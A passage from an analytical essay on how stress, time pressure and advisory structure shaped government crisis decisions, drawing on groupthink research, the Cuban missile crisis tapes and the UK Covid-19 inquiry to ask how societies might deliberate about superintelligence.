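Unlike Herek and his colleagues, Schafer and Crichlow (1996) asked what makes a decision process faulty. In *Antecedents of groupthink*, they traced faulty processes to leadership style, procedure and patterns of group behaviour. In 2002 they compared these influences directly with stress and lack of time.

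For that study, Schafer and Crichlow chose 31 foreign-policy decisions made between 1975 and 1993. They defined three kinds of variables: situational factors, such as stress and limited time; structural factors, such as impartial leadership and methodical procedure; and information processing, meaning how the group searches for and handles information. They then read case studies of each decision and coded what they found.

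They then surveyed 21 foreign-policy experts about the outcomes, asking how each decision had affected national interests and the level of international conflict. To separate the influences, they used linear regression, which in simplified form looks like this:

outcome = b₀ + b₁ × situation + b₂ × structure + b₃ × information processing + error

Each b is the average difference in outcome between decisions that are one point apart on its factor and equal on the others. For example, b₂ compares a well-organised group with a badly organised one under the same stress.

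Structure and information processing were both significantly related to the outcomes, for national interests and for conflict. The situational factors mattered very little.

An equation like this one can understate the effect of stress. Suppose stress does harm only by making people handle information badly. Then b₁ will be close to zero when researchers compare decisions in which people handled information equally well, even though stress caused the harm. But Schafer and Crichlow also tested whether situational factors affected the quality of information processing, and found very little effect there too. George's causal chain runs from threat through coping to information processing, so this finding is direct evidence against it, at least as a general description of governments.

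In a later book, *Groupthink Versus High-Quality Decision Making in International Relations*, Schafer and Crichlow extended their work to 39 cases across nine administrations and also examined leaders' personalities. They again concluded that the decision process significantly affects results. Since the same two scholars carried out both projects, the book is not an independent replication.

Keller, Yang and James (2022) come closest to an outside check. In *Decision-Making in U.S. Foreign Policy Crises*, they coded every American case in the International Crisis Behavior dataset. The president's traits, the structure of the advisory system and the political context all helped to explain how severe American violence was, even after they allowed for the setting of the conflict and the difference in power between the two sides. This supports the claim that the organisation of advice affects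 what governments do, but it doesn't show that better-organised presidents got better results, because a more violent response is not always a worse decision.

#### Following one government through a crisis

Comparing different crises is difficult because they differ in much more than stress. Michael Brecher's project on crisis behaviour also produced a series of case volumes that follow a single government as a crisis builds up, peaks and subsides. The leaders and institutions stay largely the same, so changes in how they decide are easier to connect with changes in stress. According to these volumes, officials often maintained or even improved the quality of their decision-making as stress rose.

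This agrees with the scores from the missile crisis and with the higher complexity under grave threats. One reason may be that leaders set aside other business during a crisis. A president who normally gives a foreign dispute twenty minutes a week may give it whole days when war seems possible, and the extra attention could outweigh any harm that stress does to his thinking. If so, governments may neglect a danger like superintelligence most when there is no crisis.

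### Why stress could still matter

The samples in these studies are too small to detect modest effects, so the results don't show that stress and short deadlines are harmless. The laboratory experiments found that acute stress impaired working memory by about 0.2 standard deviations. If stress worsened governments' decisions by that much, and half the cases were stressful and half calm, the correlation between stress and decision quality would be about 0.1. A study of 31 cases would detect a correlation of that size about one time in twelve. To detect it four times in five, researchers would need nearly 800 crises, but the entire International Crisis Behavior dataset has 512.

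Larger effects could also escape notice if stress varied too little. Researchers tend to choose important and dramatic decisions, so the calmest cases in their samples may still have been tense. A doctor who studied only patients with fevers of between 39 and 40 degrees would learn little about what fever does to people. The standard formula for this problem is:

r′ = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

Here r is the correlation across the full range of cases, r′ is the correlation in the sample, and u is the spread of stress in the sample divided by its spread in the full range. If r is 0.5 and u is 0.4, researchers should expect an r′ of only about 0.22. Group structure may vary more than stress within the same sample, since one president encourages argument and the next announces his preference. Group structure would then look more important than stress even if the two mattered equally.

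Crisis samples only let researchers compare tense decisions with very tense ones, so they don't show how deliberating in safety differs from deliberating under threat. One would need to know that difference to decide whether existential security should come first in planning for superintelligence.

#### Hindsight

The findings about structure and information processing are open to outcome bias, because coders work mostly from accounts by historians who already knew the outcome. Historians have more reason to look for an ignored warning after a disaster than after a success. Coders will therefore find more faults in the failures, and the decision process will seem to predict the outcome even if it had no effect on it.

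Using separate experts to rate the outcomes doesn't solve the problem, because the bias is already in the accounts. The bias affects complexity scores less, because they are based on what leaders said at the time and scorers read the paragraphs in shuffled order. Researchers could reduce the bias in process ratings by giving coders only minutes and memoranda from before the decision, with the names removed, but it would be hard to disguise a famous crisis.

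A link between process and outcome also does not show that one causes the other, because a hard crisis can affect both. A strong and determined opponent may leave a government with no good options, confuse its advisers and cause a bad outcome. Beardsley and Wilkenfeld argue that whether a defender responds violently should depend on whether the challenger used violence first, and that the adversary's military strength and allies affect how strong that connection is. If a study leaves out the opponent, readers may credit or blame the advisers for what the opponent did.

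#### American crises and the missing war

The evidence also relies heavily on American cases. All 19 crises that Herek and his colleagues studied were American, as were all the cases that Keller and his colleagues coded. American presidents have large staffs, rival departments and a press that looks for mistakes. A dictator whose advisers are afraid of him, or the head of an AI company whose board meets four times a year, might respond to stress differently. The complexity studies include European, Soviet, Arab and Israeli leaders, but they measure only one aspect of decision-making.

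None of the crises ended in nuclear war. George noted in 1986 that American and Soviet forces had never fought each other in any confrontation between their governments, mainly, he thought, because both sides feared nuclear war. If he was right, extreme danger sometimes makes leaders more careful. But luck could also explain the record. If ten confrontations each carried a 10% risk of nuclear war, there would still be about a 35% chance that none of them led to one.

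The outcome ratings can't separate these explanations. Experts rate a crisis knowing that it ended without a nuclear exchange, and they judge the effects that followed. If a government ran a 10% risk of nuclear war and no war followed, its decision may score well on both national interests and international conflict. At best, then, the studies show how process relates to the ordinary range of diplomatic success and failure. An irreversible mistake about superintelligence would lie outside that range, as a nuclear war would have.

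## The Cuban missile crisis as evidence

People often cite the Cuban missile crisis as evidence that leaders facing nuclear war can decide well if they have time to think. The crisis also left an unusually full record, because President Kennedy secretly taped many of his meetings with about 15 advisers known as the ExComm (Executive Committee of the National Security Council). Historians can therefore compare what the participants said at the time with what they remembered later.

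### From discovery to settlement

On 14 October 1962, an American U-2 spy plane photographed Soviet missiles in Cuba. Kennedy met his advisers about them on 16 October. Naftali and Zelikow's *Meeting on the Cuban Missile Crisis on 16 October 1962* gives the transcript of that evening's discussion. General Marshall Carter of the CIA expected the missiles to be fully operational within two weeks, though one might be ready much sooner. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, who head the armed services, wanted to attack whether or not the missiles were ready.

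Maxwell Taylor, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, saw no need to hurry. He wanted two or three more days of photographs, then a surprise strike on both the missiles and Cuba's military aircraft. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, said that even a small strike could not take place before Saturday 20 October. Kennedy had a few days to think simply because the armed forces needed that time to prepare.

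McNamara also described two alternatives to an attack. The United States could approach Fidel Castro, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev and its own allies, but he thought this would probably fail and make a later attack almost impossible. Or it could blockade Cuba to keep out further offensive weapons and keep the island under open surveillance.

Keeping the discovery secret gave Kennedy the rest of the week to deliberate, because neither Moscow nor the American public could press him for a response. He kept to his announced schedule and hosted a formal lunch for the crown prince of Libya on the first day. But Soviet crews kept working, and by 19 October the CIA was reporting that two of the medium-range missile sites were operational. *Meeting with the Joint Chiefs of Staff on the Cuban Missile Crisis*, a transcript from that day, records Taylor still recommending a surprise attack.

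Kennedy chose the blockade and announced it on television on Monday 22 October. He explained in The American Presidency Project's *Television and Radio Interview* (1962) that it was a minimum step, which left him free to do more if it failed. The blockade let him postpone deciding whether to attack.

Two days later, about two dozen Soviet ships were heading for Cuba. One ExComm member told The Saturday Evening Post (1962) that everyone in the room had expected to have to sink a ship within hours. The magazine reported that Kennedy was determined to give Khrushchev time to think.

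U Thant, the head of the United Nations, secured some of that time. He proposed that for two or three weeks the Soviet Union stop shipping arms and the United States suspend the blockade. Khrushchev accepted, but Kennedy refused because work on the missile sites would have continued. On 25 October, U Thant asked Khrushchev to keep his ships away from the blockade line. Welch and Blight (1987), in *The Eleventh Hour of the Cuban Missile Crisis*, point out that this let Khrushchev hold his ships back without seeming to obey the Americans.

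On 26 October, Khrushchev suggested in a private letter that he could withdraw if the United States promised not to invade Cuba. The next day, before Kennedy had replied, Khrushchev publicly demanded that the United States also remove its Jupiter missiles from Turkey, a NATO ally. Then an anti-aircraft missile shot down a U-2 over Cuba and killed its pilot, Rudolf Anderson. The advisers discussed whether to attack the launch site the following day, but Kennedy put off retaliation and brought the discussion back to Turkey.

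Welch and Blight found a sense of urgency in that day's transcript but no clear reason why the advisers believed they had little time left. The longer-range missiles would not be ready until December, and some of the others might already have been ready for a week. The advisers may have feared another accident, or thought the missiles would be harder to remove once the world had got used to them.

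That evening, Robert Kennedy, the president's brother and attorney general, met the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin. He offered a public promise not to invade Cuba and, by his own account, asked for a commitment by the next day. He also pledged to remove the missiles from Turkey as long as nobody announced it, according to Duck of Minerva's *On the Legitimating Effects of Brinksmanship*. Khrushchev accepted on Sunday 28 October. The Americans had given him about a day to respond, though they had taken nearly a week to choose their own first move.

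### Janis's model case and McCauley's two decisions

Irving Janis considered the ExComm a model of careful deliberation. In his account, Kennedy had learned from the Bay of Pigs and organised the discussions so that members would examine every option and the objections to it. Kennedy stayed away from some meetings to avoid influencing them.

Parts of the first evening's transcript support Janis. McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, repeatedly asked Carter how analysts knew what a particular Soviet missile could do, because acting on a bad guess would be catastrophic. His questions were reasonable, since Carter thought the missiles used solid fuel, whereas Welch and Blight describe them as liquid-fuelled. McNamara said he had spent part of the day trying and failing to prove that the missiles were not medium-range.

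Clark McCauley distinguished two decisions in the crisis. Decision A was the group's quick agreement on a tough military response, and Decision B was its careful choice of the blockade. He classified only Decision A as groupthink.

Decisions A and B had the same leader and largely the same advisers, and the antecedents of groupthink don't explain the difference between them well. According to Esser, McCauley found six of his eight antecedents in Decision A and five in Decision B.

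The advisers may have agreed on Decision A quickly because they saw little need to debate it. On 19 October, Taylor told Kennedy that the Joint Chiefs had agreed from the outset that the United States could not accept Cuba as a missile base. On the ExComm's first evening, Bundy asked how far the missiles changed the strategic balance. McNamara replied that the Chiefs thought they changed it substantially, but that he thought they did not change it at all. The group still planned to remove the missiles. A council on superintelligence could similarly hear doubts about whether anyone needs to build it, then spend years deciding who should build it and how.

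Still, the group gave diplomacy some consideration. Minutes from 19 October record McNamara saying that the United States would at least have to give up its missile bases in Turkey and Italy. A week later, Kennedy told the ExComm that only an invasion or a trade would get the Soviet missiles out. The settlement included a trade that most of his advisers had opposed.

### What the recordings changed

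Steyer and Laroche (2013), in *Book review*, note that Janis relied on memoirs and interviews. The participants' accounts were misleading, especially about Turkey. In WNYC Studios' *Missile Crisis Memories*, the journalist Fred Kaplan says that several former advisers admitted in 1982 that the official story was false.

Welch and Blight studied the transcript of 27 October, in which Kennedy repeatedly returned to the idea of trading the Jupiter missiles in Turkey. He argued that most people would find the trade reasonable, that the missiles were obsolete, and that the allies would blame the United States if its refusal led to war. Earlier accounts had said that he never seriously considered the trade.

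Kennedy had also prepared a way to make the trade. Dean Rusk, his secretary of state, revealed in 1987 that Kennedy had told him to dictate a statement to Andrew Cordier at Columbia University in which U Thant would propose removing both sides' missiles. Cordier was to pass it on only after a further signal, which never came. According to Rusk, nobody else knew of the plan.

This evidence weakens an earlier psychological explanation of Kennedy's behaviour. *Rationality at the Brink (1978)* argued that he avoided a painful conflict between peace and American prestige by persuading himself that refusing to compromise would preserve both. But on 27 October he openly weighed the damage a trade would do to NATO against the danger of war.

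The transcript also contradicts what participants remembered of the mood. Theodore Sorensen, Kennedy's speechwriter, recalled a "rancorous" meeting that night, and others remembered growing pressure for an air strike. Welch and Blight found no shouting or lost tempers in the day's recordings, and little enthusiasm for major military action. But the tapes cover only some of the discussions, and Stern (2000), in *The Kennedy Tapes*, mentions their poor sound quality.

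Welch and Blight agreed with Janis that the ExComm had avoided groupthink, although they noticed that the vice-president, Lyndon Johnson, was silent when Kennedy was in the room and talked freely after Kennedy left. They found it ironic that the full group's openness may not have mattered much by that evening, because Kennedy was making crucial decisions with only a few people. Taylor, for example, never learned that Robert Kennedy had gone to see Dobrynin.

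#### Robert Kennedy's memoir

Sheldon Stern, the historian at the Kennedy Library, was the first person outside the ExComm to hear the tapes of its meetings. In History News Network's *The Cuban Missile Crisis ExComm Meetings*, he compares the tapes with *Thirteen Days*, Robert Kennedy's influential memoir, and concludes that the memoir's account is largely fictional. The book presents Robert Kennedy as an early supporter of the blockade, but on the tapes he argued for an invasion on the first day and, late in the second week, suggested bombing the missiles to avoid a confrontation at sea.

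Stern also found that Kennedy resisted almost unanimous pressure to reject the Turkish trade. This supports Janis's view that the advisers did not just follow their leader. But it undermines the idea that good group discussion produced the settlement, because Kennedy would not have offered the private assurance if he had deferred to the majority.

Researchers disagree about the advice of Llewellyn Thompson, a former ambassador to Moscow. Welch and Blight thought he was the only adviser who judged the Soviet position accurately on 27 October, because he argued that Khrushchev might settle without a public trade. Stern called his advice erratic and contradictory. Both assessments could be right, because Welch and Blight were describing one day and Stern was judging the whole series of meetings.

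#### Consequences that dropped out of the conversation

The sociologist David Gibson used the tapes to study how the group talked. In *Talk at the Brink* (2012) and an earlier article, he treats deliberation as telling stories about the future. The events in such a story haven't happened yet, so nobody can correct it from experience, and leaving out one step can change the ending.

A strong objection to the blockade was that it would not remove the missiles already in Cuba. Soviet crews would finish preparing them, and the United States might then have to attack missiles that were ready to fire, risking a launch that could kill millions of Americans. In *Avoiding catastrophe*, Gibson (2011) argues that Kennedy's choice of the blockade depended on his advisory group ceasing to discuss this danger. Members left it out, censored themselves, spoke vaguely, or interrupted or ignored someone who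 raised it.

Steyer and Laroche's review describes three decisions that Gibson analysed in this way:

| Decision | What the group avoided | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| How to respond to the missiles | The danger of attacking them later, once they were operational | The blockade came to seem acceptable |
| Which ships to stop | What might follow if ships passed | The group put off deciding until several had gone through |
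| Which of Khrushchev's offers to answer | An open challenge to Kennedy, who disagreed with most advisers | Kennedy accepted the private offer officially and offered the Turkish missiles unofficially |

The second row conflicts with the magazine's report that Kennedy deliberately gave Khrushchev time at the blockade line. In Gibson's account, Kennedy let several ships through because the group was still undecided when they arrived. The delay may have helped Khrushchev just as much either way, but it would be evidence of skilful crisis management only if it was deliberate.

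Janis admired the group for repeatedly returning to its options, but Gibson heard members retell the same stories as if for the first time, without ever comparing the options systematically. By Janis and Mann's checklist, the members may have failed to keep examining the risks of their preferred choice. Welch and Blight also found no planning on 27 October for how to limit a war with the Soviet Union if fighting began. They took this as a sign that the advisers were confident of avoiding war, but it also matches the last item on the checklist, a failure to prepare for setbacks.

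Gibson's finding suggests that a better process doesn't always lead to a better decision. If the advisers had kept the danger of attacking later in mind, they might have chosen to attack at once. But people sometimes stop repeating an objection because everyone has heard it or because they no longer believe it. The tapes record what members said but not what Kennedy was thinking, so they can't show whether he had forgotten the danger or decided to accept it.

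### Two advisers who may have broken down

A high official told George in 1984 that two important members of the group had been unable to cope with the stress. They became passive, and others took over their duties. Sorensen and Robert Kennedy had already written about how exhaustion and pressure affected some participants, without naming anyone.

The recordings do not support the story. Rumours usually named Rusk, and Robert Kennedy said privately in 1965 that Rusk had suffered an almost complete breakdown. But Welch and Blight found him lucid throughout the transcript of 27 October, and their enquiries produced only inconsistent hearsay. Stern reports that Rusk attended 19 of the 20 recorded meetings and spoke often. This is good evidence that Rusk did not collapse for long, but the tapes tell us less about quieter advisers, because someone who has become passive may sound the same as someone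 who has nothing to add.

The story now also looks better supported than it is. Richard Ned Lebow, who studied how crises go wrong, stated as fact that two advisers had become passive, but he cited George, whose source was one unnamed official.

### What the ExComm did not know or control

On the first evening, Carter said he had no evidence of nuclear warheads near the launchers. The National Security Archive's *Cuban Missile Crisis @ 60* (2022) reports that Soviet warheads had been in Cuba since 4 October and stayed until 1 December, and that American intelligence never detected them. The Soviet force also had tactical nuclear weapons, which are short-range battlefield arms. Taylor's plan called for about five days of air strikes, possibly followed by an invasion, so American troops could have landed within range of undetected nuclear weapons.

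A much smaller decision could also have started a nuclear war. Four Soviet submarines had left for Cuba, each carrying one nuclear torpedo. The ExComm discussed the Navy's plan to signal submarines by dropping practice depth charges, but did not know about the torpedoes. On 27 October, American ships and aircraft forced one of the submarines, B-59, to the surface.

Accounts of what happened next differ. The National Security Archive (2022) gives the version of Ryurik Ketov, who commanded another of the submarines. B-59 had surfaced at night to charge its batteries, and American planes flew low overhead, shining searchlights and firing their guns. Its captain, Valentin Savitsky, thought war had begun and ordered the crew to dive and prepare the nuclear torpedo, but a signalling officer and his equipment were blocking the narrow stairway. Vasily Arkhipov, the brigade's chief of staff, saw that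 the Americans were signalling and not attacking. He calmed Savitsky down, and the order never reached the torpedo officer.

Vadim Orlov, who was on board, placed the outburst before the submarine surfaced. In his account, which the National Security Archive has published in translation, Savitsky controlled his anger, consulted Arkhipov and another officer, and decided to surface. Arkhipov publicly confirmed that the captain was confused but did not discuss the nuclear torpedo or his own part. Nobody can say how close Savitsky came to firing, but the outcome depended on people and events that the ExComm knew nothing about.

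American forces also did things that Kennedy had not ordered. On 27 October, a U-2 on a routine air-sampling mission strayed over Siberia. A few days earlier, the general in charge of American nuclear bombers had sent a high alert order without the usual code, so that Soviet listeners would hear it. McNamara learned of this only in 1987. On 8 November, while diplomats were still arguing over Soviet bombers in Cuba, American-sponsored saboteurs blew up a factory there. They had entered the island before the crisis.

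McNamara later questioned whether anyone can manage such a crisis, according to the National Security Archive (2024). *The unbearable lightness of luck*, which reviews research on the limits of control in nuclear crises, warns that overconfidence is dangerous. Leaders who credit their own skill for a lucky escape may take the same risk again.

Deliberation still deserves some of the credit, because it made the accidents less dangerous. Arkhipov could see that the Americans were signalling because they were. If the United States had been bombing Cuba that day, Savitsky's belief that war had begun would have been harder to correct. Khrushchev also deserves credit for holding back his ships and accepting terms that gave him less in public than he had demanded.

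### Did more time prevent a nuclear war?

The popular inference is that Kennedy would probably have ordered an attack if forced to decide within a day, and that an attack would probably have led to nuclear war.

Kennedy supported the first claim. In an interview in December 1962, he said his advisers had frequently changed their minds over five or six days, and would probably have chosen less prudently if they had had to act in the first 24 hours. He also recalled that several members of Congress favoured a different response when he showed them the evidence on 22 October. He thought they would have agreed with him if they had spent five days on the problem. Welch and Blight found the meetings of 16 October more hawkish than those of 27 October, which is also consistent with the claim.

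But there are reasons for doubt. Kennedy was defending a decision that had already succeeded. McNamara described a blockade on the first evening, so the group did not need a week to think of one, though it may have needed the time to accept it. The Joint Chiefs still wanted to attack after three days of discussion. Because the earliest possible strike was four days away, Kennedy could have ordered one on Tuesday and cancelled it on Friday.

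Kennedy's previous Cuban crisis also shows that time is not enough to ensure a good decision. He had nearly three months in office before the Bay of Pigs invasion, and he admitted in the same interview that the unanimous advice he received from the executive branch was wrong. The group may have done better in 1962 because of how it used its time, or because of what Kennedy had learned from failure.

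The second claim is harder to assess because no one can now find out what Khrushchev or his officers would have done. Sorensen reported that Kennedy put the chance of the Soviets going to war between one in three and even. Taylor and two other hawks thought American nuclear superiority would have deterred any military response. The hidden tactical weapons make their confidence look misplaced, at least if an invasion had followed the strike.

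Some invented numbers show how little the peaceful ending proves. Suppose Kennedy had a 70% chance of attacking if he decided in a day and a 20% chance if he decided in a week. Suppose also that an attack carried a 30% risk of nuclear war and a blockade 5%. The total risk would be:

one day: 0.7 × 0.30 + 0.3 × 0.05 = 22.5%

one week: 0.2 × 0.30 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 10%

Time would then have cut the risk by more than half, but the world would probably have avoided nuclear war in either case, with a chance of 77.5% after a day's thought and 90% after a week's. Someone might consider this account and one in which the risk was 22.5% regardless of time equally likely. Learning that the crisis ended peacefully should raise that person's confidence that time helped from 50% to only about 54%. Most of the evidence about time has to come from how people's views changed during the week, which is why the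 recordings matter more than the outcome.

The crisis also shows that taking more time can be dangerous. During the week of secrecy, the advisers could think before the two sides' forces confronted each other, although the missiles were getting closer to ready. After the blockade began, American and Soviet forces were in contact at sea and in the air, and each day brought another chance of an accident. If that chance had been 2% a day, the total risk would have been about 11% over six days and 35% over three weeks. A longer pause of the kind U Thant proposed would have been safer only if it had also reduced the daily risk, for instance by keeping ships and submarines apart.

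The crisis shows that a frightened government can question its experts, change its mind and accept an unpopular compromise. One case can't show how often governments manage this, or whether they would manage it in different conditions. Wheeler and Williams argue in *Surviving the Unmanageable* that the assumptions behind Cold War crisis management no longer hold, because more nuclear powers are now involved and technology is less predictable. Kennedy had one main opponent, Khrushchev, who could order Soviet ships to stop and bring the missiles home.

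## What happens when threat lasts for years

The ExComm worked under an acute threat that lasted thirteen days. People deliberating about superintelligence might live under threat for years, which would affect them differently from a short crisis. Stress hormones subside within hours, officials can't work through the night indefinitely, and people who have lived with a danger for a year may stop thinking about it. Changes in a country's laws and customs may take years to appear. The evidence on these slower effects is thinner, because researchers can't keep people under threat for years in a laboratory, and in real societies much else changes over the same period.

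### Fatigue and chronic stress

Fatigue can affect leaders within weeks. George mentions that Yitzhak Rabin, Israel's army chief of staff, temporarily gave up his duties during the long crisis before the 1967 war. He was either visibly overstressed or suffering from nicotine poisoning.

The Covid-19 pandemic kept Britain's scientific advisers under pressure for years. Heather Hallett, who chairs the public inquiry into Britain's response, describes their workload in her second report, which covers political decisions (Hallett (2025), *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C*). Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser, told her that he had very little respite for more than two years. Jonathan Van-Tam, a deputy chief medical officer, recalled working about 16 hours a day, seven days a week, at the start. Most of the outside scientists were unpaid and still had university jobs. Graham Medley,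 who co-chaired the main group of modellers, said that they made up for a lack of resources by working longer hours. He said this may have hurt their performance, but nobody measured whether it did.

Chronic stress, meaning strain that continues for weeks or longer, might make people more vulnerable to a new shock or more resistant to it. *Perceived chronic stress influences the effect of acute stress on cognitive flexibility* (Knauft, Waldron and colleagues, 2021) tested this with 95 students. The students rated how overwhelming and uncontrollable their lives had felt over the past month, on a scale from 0 to 40. They then took the card-sorting test of flexibility, held one hand in either icy or warm water for three minutes, and took the test again.

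Among students with low or medium chronic stress, the icy-water group was less flexible than the warm-water group. The difference was not significant among highly stressed students, but there were only 16 of them.

In a second experiment, with 33 women, the team measured chronic stress about two weeks before the icy water. The fitted model implies:

extra errors after icy water = 6.05 − 0.29 × chronic stress score

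An error here means continuing to sort by the old rule. The model predicts that a woman who scored 10 for chronic stress would make about three more errors after icy water than after warm, while one who scored 20 would make almost no extra errors. At a score of 30, it predicts fewer errors after icy water than after warm.

Chronically stressed people may react less to a shock because they are already inflexible, rather than because they are resilient. In the calm group, after warm water, each extra point of chronic stress was associated with 0.17 more errors, so a woman who scored 30 would make about 3.4 more than one who scored 10. However, the sample was tiny, and the model as a whole was not quite statistically significant.

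Knauft and colleagues also describe an earlier study by Conor Liston's team, in which students under high chronic stress were worse at switching between rules. The impairment disappeared after a month of reduced stress, so recovery from chronic stress may take weeks rather than a night.

### Habituation and interruption

Many people get used to a repeated stressor. In 1995, Clemens Kirschbaum and colleagues put 20 men through the Trier Social Stress Test on five days. Cortisol rose only on the first day in 13 men, but rose sharply every time in the other seven. If political leaders differ as much, a long threat could leave most of a council calm and a few members constantly alarmed.

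Getting used to a threat spares people some of the harm of stress, but it can happen even when the danger hasn't shrunk. When George wrote in 1986, the superpowers had not had a war-threatening crisis since 1973. Over the same period, more accurate missiles and shorter warning times had made any future crisis more dangerous, which people would have missed if they judged the risk by how frightened they felt.

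A lasting threat can also produce repeated emergencies that interrupt slower work. Suppose a review of AI safeguards needs T months of unbroken work, emergencies arrive at random at an average rate of λ per month, and the reviewers have to start again after each one. Then:

expected time to finish = (exp(λT) − 1) / λ

If every emergency forced a group to start over, a three-month review would take about 3.9 months on average with two emergencies a year, but 19 months with one every month. Real groups lose less time because they keep notes, though they may not keep good ones under pressure. Frank Atherton, the chief medical officer for Wales, told the Covid inquiry that he had lacked the resources to take comprehensive notes of his early meetings with ministers.

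In George's account, a stressful event often makes an organisation search more widely for information and loosens its bureaucratic routines, if there is enough time. Frequent or perpetual crises narrow the search. They also leave officials less time to adapt their contingency plans, so officials are more likely to apply the plans mechanically to situations they do not fit. Secrecy makes this worse, because fewer outsiders can examine a department's favourite plan before it reaches the leader.

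Suppose a government has a plan for responding to secret AI training by a rival state. It could revise the plan if it had a year to study the first suspected violation. But if new suspicions arose every fortnight, it might respond to a company's accident as if a hostile state were responsible.

People can also learn between crises, but only if they survive their early mistakes. George thought the United States and the Soviet Union had learned some basic rules of prudence over 40 years of rivalry, although they were better at managing dangerous crises than at avoiding them.

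### Stricter norms

Societies may adapt to lasting threat by becoming stricter. *Differences between tight and loose cultures* (Gelfand, Raver and colleagues, 2011) reports a survey of 6,823 people in 33 nations. It defines a culture as tight if it has many strong norms and little tolerance for people who break them, and loose if its norms are weak and it tolerates deviance. Respondents rated six statements about their country, including one about how many norms people are supposed to follow. Pakistan, Malaysia and Singapore were among the tightest nations, and Ukraine, Estonia and the Netherlands were among the loosest.

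Tighter nations had, on average, faced more danger. After allowing for national wealth, tightness correlated at 0.41 with territorial threats from neighbours between 1918 and 2001, and at 0.36 with the historical prevalence of disease. The first correlation accounts for about 17% of the variation between nations, and with only 33 nations, its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.08 to 0.66. Israel was among the loosest nations despite its many wars, so threat isn't the only influence.

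Comparing countries at one point in time can't show that threat made them strict. *Changes in social norms during the early stages of the COVID-19 pandemic* (Andrighetto, Szekely and colleagues, 2024) came closer to testing this by repeating a 2019 survey of 43 countries between March and July 2020, with 30,431 respondents across both rounds. People became stricter about washing their hands, but the overall tightness of norms and the frequency of punishing rule-breakers fell slightly, and most other norms showed no robust change. The researchers had expected norms to tighten generally.

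The two studies are compatible if cultures tighten over generations. Andrighetto and colleagues covered only the first months of the pandemic, so their result suggests that broad change takes longer than that. A deliberation of several years would fall between these two timescales, and neither study provides evidence about that range.

Tightening might make a society better at enforcing an agreement on AI, since looser societies had less success in limiting early Covid-19 cases and deaths. But looser cultures are more open to new ideas, and a society needs that openness while it is still deciding what to agree on.

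### Rallies and emergency powers

Political reactions to an attack are much faster. In 1970 the political scientist John Mueller described how Americans rally behind their president after a sudden and dramatic international event. In Gallup's polls, approval of George W. Bush rose from 51% just before the attacks of 11 September 2001 to 90% about two weeks later, then returned to about 50% in the autumn of 2003. The public can rally even after a failure. Kennedy's approval reached 83%, the highest of his presidency, just after the failed Bay of Pigs invasion.

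The political scientist Richard Brody argued that rallies in public support for a president depend partly on whether opposition politicians hold back their criticism. When they do, the public hears little reason to doubt the president. This can narrow a national debate much as self-censorship narrows discussion in a meeting. Three days after the September 11 attacks, the House of Representatives voted 420 to 1, and the Senate 98 to 0, to let the president use force against those responsible. Later presidents relied on the same law to fight groups that had not existed in 2001.

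Other emergency measures have outlasted the alarm that produced them. In November 1974, the British Parliament passed the Prevention of Terrorism (Temporary Provisions) Act about a week after bombs killed 21 people in Birmingham pubs. The powers were due to expire after six months, but Parliament kept renewing or re-enacting them until a permanent law replaced them in 2001. The United States declared a national emergency over Iran in 1979, and presidents were still renewing it every year more than four decades later. The state of emergency that followed the 2015 Paris attacks lasted almost two years, and France wrote versions of several of its powers into ordinary law before ending it.

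These examples are prominent and may not be typical. *Autocratization by Decree* (2021), by Anna Lührmann and Bryan Rooney, covered 60 democracies between 1974 and 2016 and found that democracy was 75% more likely to erode under a state of emergency. Some of these countries may already have been in trouble, which could explain both the emergency and the erosion. A long-lived power also doesn't prove that legislators stopped thinking, because the threat may persist, as the IRA's bombing campaign did into the 1990s. But a measure put together in a few days can set policy for decades. If governments rushed to approve a crash programme to build superintelligence after a rival's breakthrough, they might find it hard to stop when the fear had passed.

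### When anxiety makes people think

Research on voters suggests that some fear may be useful. In *Affective Intelligence and Political Judgment* (2000), George Marcus, Russell Neuman and Michael MacKuen argue that people normally rely on political habits, such as party loyalty. Anxiety signals that something unfamiliar may be wrong, so people pay attention, look for information and rely less on habit. In American election surveys, voters who felt anxious about their own party's candidate gave less weight to party loyalty and more to the candidates' policies and personal qualities.

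The theory seems to contradict threat rigidity, which predicts that people under threat fall back on what they know. One reason may be that the voters had months to decide and could easily find more information. In Janis and Mann's model, people in that position tend to become vigilant.

In 2008, Jonathan Ladd and Gabriel Lenz pointed out a weakness in the survey evidence. Voters may say that a candidate makes them anxious because they have already turned against him. Experiments avoid this problem, but their results are mixed. In one, Bethany Albertson and Shana Gadarian asked some participants to write down their worries about immigration and then let them browse news stories. The worried participants paid more attention to one side of the issue, and they read, remembered and agreed with more of the threatening stories.

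Feeling anxious and believing that a threat is high can have opposite effects on which policies people support. Leonie Huddy and colleagues surveyed Americans in the months after the attacks of September 2001. People who thought another attack was likely tended to favour military retaliation, while those who felt anxious were more hesitant about it. A public that thinks a rival's AI is dangerous but feels no anxiety might therefore support a confrontation more readily than an anxious public would.

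### The Covid-19 pandemic

The pandemic combined several of these processes over more than two years. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's reports are useful because the first covers the calm years before the virus and the second covers what governments did after it arrived.

#### Before 2020

According to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Statement by the Chair on the Module 1 Report* (2024), the experts who gave evidence for the first report regarded another pandemic as inevitable. The preparations were poor even though nobody had to hurry. *The Covid Inquiry has published its first in a series of reports* (2024), a summary by the barristers' chambers Serjeants' Inn, reports the inquiry's finding that the United Kingdom had prepared only for influenza.

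The inquiry also found that the range of scientific advice ministers received in those years was too narrow and that they often failed to challenge it, according to a summary by NHS Providers (2024), which represents health service trusts. Advisers lacked the freedom to express different opinions, and "groupthink" often undermined their advice. The inquiry used the word loosely to mean people thinking about the same things in the same way, and did not test Janis's model. Still, acute stress can't explain why advice was poorly challenged in years without an emergency.

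#### The first months

In her statement *Module 2 report core decision making and political governance*, Hallett called February 2020 a lost month. The governments of the United Kingdom, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland all knew that, in a reasonable worst case, the virus could infect up to 80% of the population. They still did not treat it as urgent, partly because of misleading assurances that the country was well prepared. In Janis and Mann's model, they stopped at the first question, which is whether carrying on as before is seriously risky.

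The scientists had also left lockdowns largely unexamined. John Edmunds, an epidemiologist who advised the government, said he and his colleagues were slow to model them in detail because they were unsure whether such radical measures were politically acceptable. By the middle of March, infections were growing exponentially and the advice had become stark. All four governments imposed a lockdown on 23 March, without a strategy for ending it.

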